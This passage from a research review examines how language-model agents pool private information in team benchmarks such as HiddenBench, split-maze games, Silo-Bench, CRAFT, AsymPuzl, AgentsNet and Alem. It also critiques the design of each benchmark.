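Knowing that their information might differ was not enough for people either. Stasser and Titus warned all their participants that other group members might have information they lacked, and most groups still chose the wrong candidate. Some later studies were more explicit. In *The Neuropeptide Oxytocin Enhances Information Sharing and Group Decision Making Quality*, participants were told that each group member had received different information.

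Agents can also discover for themselves that they have different information, because one unfamiliar fact is enough to reveal it. Li and colleagues found that the most successful models noticed the difference (one agent remarked, "Your point about the dam is new to me") and then asked what else the others knew.

HiddenBench therefore tests both whether agents notice that others may know something different and whether they pool the facts. In the two-bit game, however, both agents know from the start who sees which bit. A developer who builds a team of agents can usually tell them who has access to what, so their performance after being told may better predict how a deployed team would do. The ability to notice matters more when agents from different organisations meet and nobody can tell them who knows what.

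### Consilience: a program that runs the meeting

Consilience, the program that Babu and colleagues published in August 2026, runs the discussion but leaves the decision to the agents. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. The program uses these reports and the transcript to calculate a score for the state of the discussion,

J = α₁H + α₂D + α₃R − α₄G + α₅C + α₆P,

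where lower is better and the α's are fixed weights. H is the group's uncertainty, D the disagreement between agents, R how much the last message repeated, G how much new evidence it contained, C the length of the transcript, and P a penalty for growing confident early on weak evidence.

The program then chooses one of four requests. In the simplest version, it follows fixed rules:

| Situation | Request | Who answers |
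|---|---|---|
| The group is confident, but recent evidence is weak | Challenge the leading option | The agent that disagrees most with the group |
| Agents disagree strongly | Explain the disagreement | The agent that disagrees most with the group |
| Messages are repetitive or uninformative | Give one new fact | The agent that has spoken least |
| Anything else | Give a short piece of relevant evidence | The agent that has spoken least |

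On HiddenBench, groups of 12 different models averaged 83 per cent with these rules, compared with 26 per cent when the agents simply took turns. More elaborate versions, in which a trained network or a language model chose the request, did slightly worse, at 77 to 80 per cent.

Babu and colleagues also offer a statistical guarantee about the program's choices. They define the regret of a request as the difference between the J it leads to and the lowest J any available request would have produced. They run practice discussions and record the regret of the program's choice at each round. Suppose 19 practice discussions reach the third round and the guarantee is to hold 90 per cent of the time. The threshold for regret at that round is then the 18th smallest of the 19 regrets, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. If a new discussion resembles the practice ones, the regret of the program's choice at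 that round has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling within the threshold. If the regret exceeds the threshold, the program uses the request with the lowest regret instead.

The guarantee applies to J and not to the answer, so a group could follow well-chosen requests and still reach a wrong decision. The check also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to try out every request, including the agents' reactions to it, to find the best one.

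It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing requests cleverly. Consilience's prompts label each agent's private facts as "visible only to you" and encourage the agent to share relevant evidence, while the standard HiddenBench prompts do neither. If the groups that took turns used the standard prompts, some of the improvement may come from the new wording.

Babu and colleagues' tests suggest that the content of the requests matters more than their timing. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points on average when they stopped asking the agent that had spoken least for short evidence, and by 3.8 points when they stopped asking for a new fact. Removing the request to explain a disagreement made no difference. Choosing speakers in a fixed order worked nearly as well as Consilience's method, and slightly better on one of two measures. Li and colleagues' two-stage protocol fits this pattern,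 since it makes similar requests on a fixed schedule and also raised scores to between 73 and 80 per cent.

### Can a group beat an agent that has all the facts?

With its best controller, Consilience matched or beat the full-information baseline for 11 of the 12 models. The largest differences were among small models. Qwen3-1.7B answered correctly 26.7 per cent of the time when given all the facts, but 64.4 per cent of the time in a group that followed the fixed rules.

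The group must have used the information better than a single agent with all the facts, because it can't have had more information. Its members received the facts a few at a time, often with a note on which option each fact ruled out, and they reconsidered after every message. The agents with all the facts had to vote without any discussion. To find out whether the group itself helped, we would need to compare it with a single agent that works through the same facts in the same number of steps.

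A second benchmark, generated by Babu and colleagues, makes this clearer. In each task, three or four travellers with private preferences choose one of four holiday plans. A plan scores 2 for each requirement it meets, 1 for each preference it meets, −1 for each unwanted feature and −2 for each unacceptable one, and the right plan is the one with the highest total. On average, groups that took turns chose the right plan 49.8 per cent of the time, while agents with all the preferences did so only 36.6 per cent of the time, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Consilience reached 66.8 per cent with its best controller.

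HiddenBench's filter excludes tasks that agents fail even when they have all the facts. The holiday tasks test whether agents can add up many preferences as well as share them, and discussion may help by breaking the sum into parts, so these tasks are weaker evidence about pooling.

### Do newer models still fail?

The 15 models Li and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, but Babu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026. On HiddenBench, its groups were right 7.7 per cent of the time without discussion, 43.1 per cent when the agents took turns and 95.4 per cent with all the facts. Taking turns closed about 40 per cent of the gap between having no discussion and having all the facts, a smaller share than Gemini 2.5 Pro closed in the earlier study. With Consilience's fixed rules, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every task in the main test.

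Neither study includes the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from the TeamGym tests by Park and colleagues, which included GPT-5.5. Dividing the facts among a team lowered scores less than half as much in those tests as on HiddenBench, but the tasks are too different for this to show that newer models are better at pooling information.

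## Where does teamwork fail when language models hold parts of a map or a dataset?

In hidden profile tasks, language models mostly choose well once every agent has to disclose its facts. Other tasks stay hard even after agents start sharing information. Two agents that each hold half of a map need a common way to describe places, and agents that hold parts of a dataset still have to do a calculation after they receive each other's numbers.

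### The split maze

In a study from November 2025, Davidson and colleagues gave two agents copies of the same six-by-six grid maze. They hid about half the cells in each copy, so that only the two copies together showed the whole maze. The agents could write to each other in any form for up to 50 turns, but they had to take one step at a time and agree on each step. The researchers told the agents in the prompt that both copies had hidden cells and that the agents would need to share information.

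Another language model extracted the agreed route from each conversation. A program then checked the route under many numbering systems, so an unusual choice of coordinates did not lower the score.

The study covered 32 models, each in three settings: alone with the full map, alone with both half maps, and paired with a copy of itself. The main score was

(a − b) / a,

where a is the length of the shortest route and b is the distance still to go at the end. A pair that stops two steps short on an eight-step route scores 0.75. A pair that ends up further from the goal than it started scores below zero.

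About half the models solved nearly every maze alone with the full map. About a third did clearly worse when given two half maps, so they had trouble combining the pieces even without a partner. Nearly all the models did worse in pairs than alone.

| Model, paired with a copy of itself | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
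| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.36 | 4% |

GPT-5 was the main exception, performing almost as well in pairs as alone, even on 10-by-10 mazes. Its few recorded failures came from a numbering system that the checking program did not recognise. Small models did especially badly, although Grok 3 mini did far better than the larger Grok 3.

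The comparison between working alone and in pairs is slightly uneven, because a solo agent could review its whole route before submitting it, while a pair was committed to each step as soon as both agents agreed. Some of Claude Sonnet 4's losses also came from the scoring, which penalized its agents for sometimes splitting up and exploring separately, although the rules did not clearly forbid this. The turn limit probably mattered little. The shortest routes averaged seven to nine steps, and a pair that needed three messages per step could finish a nine-step route in 27 turns.

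The design also lacks a useful baseline without communication. Two agents that can't talk can't agree on a step, so they score zero even if the hidden cells barely matter. Testing a single agent that has one half of the map and can move without a partner's agreement would give a better idea of how much the other half helps.

### Two agents with different coordinates

In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the start was at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5). The first agent gave coordinates with the row first, but the second assumed the column came first. Those two points read the same in either order, so the agents agreed on them without noticing the mismatch.

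The first agent could see that the cell in row 1, column 2 was open, and reported it as (1, 2). The second agent read (1, 2) as row 2, column 1, which its own map showed as a wall. The first agent added to the confusion by also reporting (2, 1) as open, although its map hid that cell.

Stronger models often prevented such mistakes in their first message. o3 defined a complete coordinate system, gave its starting position, asked for the missing information and proposed what to do next. GPT-4.1 mini explained only what the symbols on its map meant. Many of the smaller models never shared their maps and instead asked about cells as they went along.

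Which model spoke first made a large difference. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair solved 52 per cent of mazes if o3 spoke first and 31 per cent if GPT-4.1 mini did. Davidson and colleagues also had o3 write only the opening message before a weaker model took over its role. That message alone substantially improved the results of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, even though o3 had seen only its own half of the map when it wrote it and so could not have supplied the solution.

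Bringing in o3 helped less the longer two weak models had already talked. One likely reason is that o3 partly adopted its partner's style. When GPT-4.1 mini opened the conversation, o3 planned a few steps at a time instead of working out the whole maze.

These results suggest that a shared coordinate system matters, but o3 also asked for the missing cells in its opening message, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. A wider analysis has the same limitation. Davidson and colleagues scored conversations from 53 pairings on whether the agents agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them. The scores had a 0.69 correlation with success, but stronger models may both do these things and plan better routes.

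### Would probabilities work better than words?

In the follow-up *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (October 2026), Shi, Hussing and colleagues removed the vocabulary problem by restricting the agents' messages. In one version, an agent could only name its preferred next move. In another, it gave a probability for each of the four directions.

A small game shows why probabilities might help. Three random bits, b₁, b₂ and b₃, are each +1 or −1. Alice sees b₁ and b₃, and Bob sees b₂. The probability that "yes" is the right answer is

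½ + 0.20b₁ + 0.15b₁b₂ + 0.10b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the bits are +1, −1 and +1. Alice doesn't know b₂, so the last two terms average out to zero for her, and she reports 0.70. Bob infers that b₁ is +1, subtracts 0.15 and reports 0.55. Alice can now infer b₂ and subtracts another 0.10 to get 0.45, so the team should answer "no".

If they can only name the likelier answer, Alice starts with "yes". Bob agrees whatever his bit is, because 0.15 is too small to outweigh 0.20. Alice learns nothing from his reply and repeats "yes". Over all combinations of bits, the pair settles on the less likely answer a quarter of the time.

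This works only because each new bit changes the reported probability in a recognisable way, which does not happen in the two-bit game.

The reported probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that actions an agent gives a 70 per cent chance of being right are right 70 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues found that for GPT-5, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, stating probabilities worked about as well as naming a move, or worse. GPT-4.1-mini gained only slightly.

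They then trained a small neural network on 100 mazes to correct the forecasts. The network received only an agent's forecast and the previous message, not the maps. On 30 other mazes, the correction at least doubled each of the four models' success rate after four rounds of messages, compared with their uncorrected forecasts.

Some of this gain had little to do with pooling information. The mazes ran from the top left corner to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97 per cent of the time. For GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that replaced any forecast favouring up or left with equal chances of down and right did about as well as the network. For GPT-5, the network did slightly better than the rule after several rounds, which suggests that the network also made more detailed use of the forecasts.

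Shi and colleagues also let GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano send full written responses. Both models then solved almost no mazes, even though GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85 per cent when it had the whole map. Restricted messages may therefore suit weaker models. The written-response test left out GPT-5, which had solved nearly every maze through ordinary conversation in the original study, so we can't conclude that strong models would also do better with probabilities.

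### Silo-Bench: computing with scattered data

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested computations that can involve much more work than a maze pair's search for one short route. They split the data for each of 30 tasks equally among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents. In each run, the agents used one of three channels: direct messages, broadcasts to everyone, or shared files. They told the agents in the prompt that no agent had enough information to solve the task alone.

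The tasks fall into three levels according to how much communication an efficient method needs.

| Level | Pattern of communication | Example | Average for the example, DeepSeek-V3.1 | Average for the level, DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Everyone reports to one collector | Find the largest number | 93.3% | 62.0% |
| II | Each agent passes a result to its neighbour | Calculate running totals along a list | 68.8% | 35.1% |
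| III | Any agent may need data from any other | Sort all the numbers | 24.4% | 11.7% |

(The percentages are the share of agents that submitted the right answer.)

To find the largest number overall, each agent needs to report only the largest number in its own part. To compute running totals, an agent needs the total of everything before its part, which its neighbour can pass on. Sorting is harder because a number held by one agent may belong anywhere in the final list.

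Across all the tasks and team sizes, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 36.9 per cent, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9 per cent and Qwen3-Next-80B 8.2 per cent. All three are open-weight models from 2025. DeepSeek-V3.1 did best with broadcasts, and GPT-OSS-120B with direct messages.

The pattern of communication explains only part of the difficulty. One level I task asks for a checksum, which combines all the numbers bit by bit, as in the two-bit game. It needs no more messages than finding the largest number, but DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged only 6.1 per cent on it. Leaving out one number nearly always changes the checksum, but changes the maximum only if that number is the largest. An agent that has heard from 28 of 100 agents has about a 28 per cent chance of knowing the largest number, but almost no chance of knowing the right checksum. In one run, an agent submitted a checksum after contacting only that many agents,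 and answered 208 instead of 114.

### Does adding agents make the task harder?

DeepSeek-V3.1's average fell from 61.2 per cent with two agents to 33.6 per cent with 20 and 18.1 per cent with 100. It scored zero on level III with 50 or more agents.

But larger teams also received more data, because Liu and colleagues kept the amount per agent constant. When they gave all the data to a single GPT-OSS-120B agent, its success rate on level I fell from 96.7 per cent with two agents' worth of data to 20.0 per cent with 100 agents' worth. Much of the decline therefore comes from the size of the problem. A fairer test of team size would split a fixed dataset among more and more agents.

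It is less clear how much the split itself lowered the scores. In their comparison with a single agent, Liu and colleagues list scores for GPT-OSS-120B in teams of two that average about 62 per cent, but their overall results give 34.4 per cent for the same model and team size. The losses they calculate from the single-agent comparison are unreliable until someone explains this difference.

### Did the agents have the data they needed?

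Liu and colleagues conclude that agents communicate well but fail to combine the information they gather. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0 per cent on level I when partly correct answers earned credit, but 62.0 per cent when only fully correct answers counted.

This gap is weak evidence, because the partial score for level I counts answers close to the right one. An agent may come close by averaging most of the data without ever receiving the rest, in which case its error would come from missing data rather than poor arithmetic.

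The message logs are more informative. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 runs, of which 153 succeeded. A failed run could have more than one of these problems:

- In 112 runs, an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others.
- In 90 runs, the agents submitted different answers.
- In 86 runs, an agent received all the data it needed but still gave a wrong answer, such as 619 instead of 620.

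The 86 runs are direct evidence of a failure to combine data. This is a serious weakness, since they make up more than a quarter of all runs, but stopping too early was more common. Stopping early may reflect poor judgement about when the agent has enough information, rather than an inability to calculate.

Stopping early can also harm the rest of the team. Once an agent submits its answer, it no longer receives or answers messages, so a teammate that still needs its data can't ask for it. This may help explain why 67 runs had both early submissions and conflicting answers. In one checksum run with 100 agents, 86 submitted the same answer and the others produced 11 different ones.

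### CRAFT: good messages that conflict

A message can also be clear and accurate without helping the team. *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) gave three "directors" different side views of a coloured block structure. A fourth agent, the builder, saw only the unfinished structure and the directors' latest messages, and could add or remove one block per turn for 20 turns.

Fifteen models served as directors, always with GPT-4o-mini as the builder. The seven proprietary models scored higher than the eight open-weight ones on reasoning about their own view and on writing informative messages. But their teams built less, averaging 0.39 on a progress scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 for the open-weight models' teams. Mistral-7B's teams reached 0.63, while those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, reached 0.29.

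Nath and colleagues trace much of the difference to "correction spirals". Directors who paid close attention to their own view more often asked the builder to remove blocks. Each request might make sense from one side, but three directors could ask for different corrections, and every removal used up a turn. A team that places 12 blocks and removes eight has only four left on the board.

The builder's role makes it hard to tell how much the messages helped. On each turn, the builder received a list of up to five moves that a program had confirmed would bring the structure closer to the target. A builder that ignored the directors and picked any move from the list would therefore make progress. Vague directors might do well because they seldom steered the builder away from the listed moves. A test with silent directors could check this. The builder was also GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly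 weak model, which may have struggled with detailed messages that a stronger model could have used.

### AsymPuzl: feedback about an answer the agent can't see

*AsymPuzl* (Cadet, Koh and Chin, 2025) tested whether feedback helps two agents recover from mistakes. Alice knows the position of each shape, Bob knows its colour, and each has to fill in the missing attribute. In a puzzle with five pieces, they can exchange messages for up to ten turns.

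| Feedback after each turn | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| Whether the agent's own answer is right | 46.7% | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Which of its own entries are wrong | 63.3% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Whether each agent's answer is right | 80.0% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| Which entries are wrong in both answers | 56.7% | 36.7% | 96.7% |

Claude 3.5 solved 26 of 30 puzzles when it received detailed feedback on its own answer, but only 11 when it also received detailed feedback on its partner's. Cadet and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the agents. An agent could learn that its partner's third entry was wrong, but couldn't see what the partner had written there. More feedback doesn't always help, especially when an agent lacks the context to use it.

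GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved every puzzle with every kind of feedback, including 20-piece puzzles when the feedback showed whether each agent's answer was right. They usually sent all their information at once and finished in about two turns. Most of the weaker models sent one fact at a time, and GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama 3.2 often ignored their partner's messages and solved no puzzles.

### AgentsNet: agreeing on a method

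Agents may understand every message but still follow incompatible methods. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) placed 4, 8 or 16 agents in a network where each could write only to its neighbours. In one of the five problems, each agent had to join a group that none of its neighbours had joined, and there were always enough groups to make this possible. If neighbours choose one after another, each can pick a group that is still free, but if they choose at the same time, they may pick the same one.

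Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, solved this problem 62 per cent of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini solved it 5 per cent of the time. In the transcripts, some agents agreed on a method too late to carry it out, and others chose a method but never told their neighbours. Agents also tended to accept what their neighbours wrote, so one agent's mistake about the network could mislead others.

In another problem, all the agents had to choose the same number, either 0 or 1. GPT-4.1 mini solved it 99 per cent of the time, but a silent team could also succeed if every agent answered 0. High scores on this problem are therefore poor evidence of communication.

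Grötschla and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in larger networks. It solved almost nothing with 100 agents.

### Alem: acting at the right moment

In Alem, the modified version of Craftax from *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, teams of three explore, gather materials, build and fight. Some tasks require two or more agents to act in the same step. In others, one agent starts the work and another has a short time to finish it. Each agent earns its own rewards by default, so Alem is not a pure common-payoff task, but the published scores measure what the team achieves.

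These agents coordinated much less well when they could not send messages. On the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's teams earned 17.5 per cent of the available coordination rewards with messages and 5.3 per cent without, while their score on ordinary tasks fell only from 13.8 to 11.6 per cent. About 36 per cent of Gemini's messages dealt with timing, compared with 22 per cent for Gemma 4 31B, whose teams earned half as many coordination rewards.

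Models that did well on ordinary tasks did not always coordinate well. In the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 came second on ordinary tasks, with 11.8 per cent, but earned 4.2 per cent of the coordination rewards, less than several much smaller models.

The study also tested six teams made up of different models. All six earned fewer coordination rewards than their members did on average when teamed with copies of themselves, although five did slightly better on ordinary tasks. The mean gap in coordination rewards was 3.3 percentage points. This may be because different models plan or phrase requests differently, but six teams are too few to establish the cause.

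### Why do the diagnoses differ?

HiddenBench, the split maze and Silo-Bench seem to identify different weaknesses in language models. Much of the disagreement follows from how the tasks work.

| | HiddenBench | Split maze | Silo-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the agents know that their information differs? | No, in the standard version | Yes | Yes |
| Do they share a vocabulary? | Yes, ordinary words are enough | Not fully, since they must agree on coordinates | Mostly, since the data have clear values |
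| What remains after the exchange? | Ruling out options | Planning a short route | Anything from comparing numbers to multiplying matrices |
| Typical failure | Facts left unsaid | Messages misunderstood, or maps never shared | Answers submitted too early, or data combined wrongly |

The maze and Silo-Bench prompts tell agents that they lack information, which gives them a reason to ask for it, but telling them is not enough. Many small models never shared their half map, even though they had been told that their partner's was different. On HiddenBench, telling GPT-4.1 that agents had different information helped only modestly.

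Vocabulary matters when a message can have two plausible meanings. "The bridge will flood" is clear to anyone who knows which bridge, but (1, 2) can refer to either of two cells. In other tasks, ordinary language may be clear enough. Zhu and colleagues gave Minecraft agents a compact language for listing their own steps and the steps they wanted from their partner. Agents using the same DeepSeek model completed nearly all the tasks in either this language or ordinary dialogue, but dialogue used 2.8 times as many output tokens, so the compact language mainly made messages shorter.

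Whether sharing all the information is enough depends on how much computation remains afterward. HiddenBench's selection of tasks largely rules out calculation errors, but Silo-Bench includes computations that a single agent often gets wrong even with all the data, so a team can communicate perfectly and still fail.

Designers can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Once a single agent has solved the task with all the information, they can put every private fact into the team's messages, in a format that all the agents understand. If the team then succeeds, it previously had trouble disclosing its facts or expressing them. To find out which, designers can provide only the format and let the agents decide what to share.

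Where teamwork fails also depends on the age of the models. GPT-5, from August 2025, nearly mastered the split maze and AsymPuzl, so not every model still struggles with misunderstood coordinates and unshared clues in simple two-agent tasks. Silo-Bench and AgentsNet tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and Silo-Bench included no proprietary ones. Alem gives the best evidence here about models from 2026. It tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and each earned less than a fifth of the coordination rewards on its hardest setting. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026.
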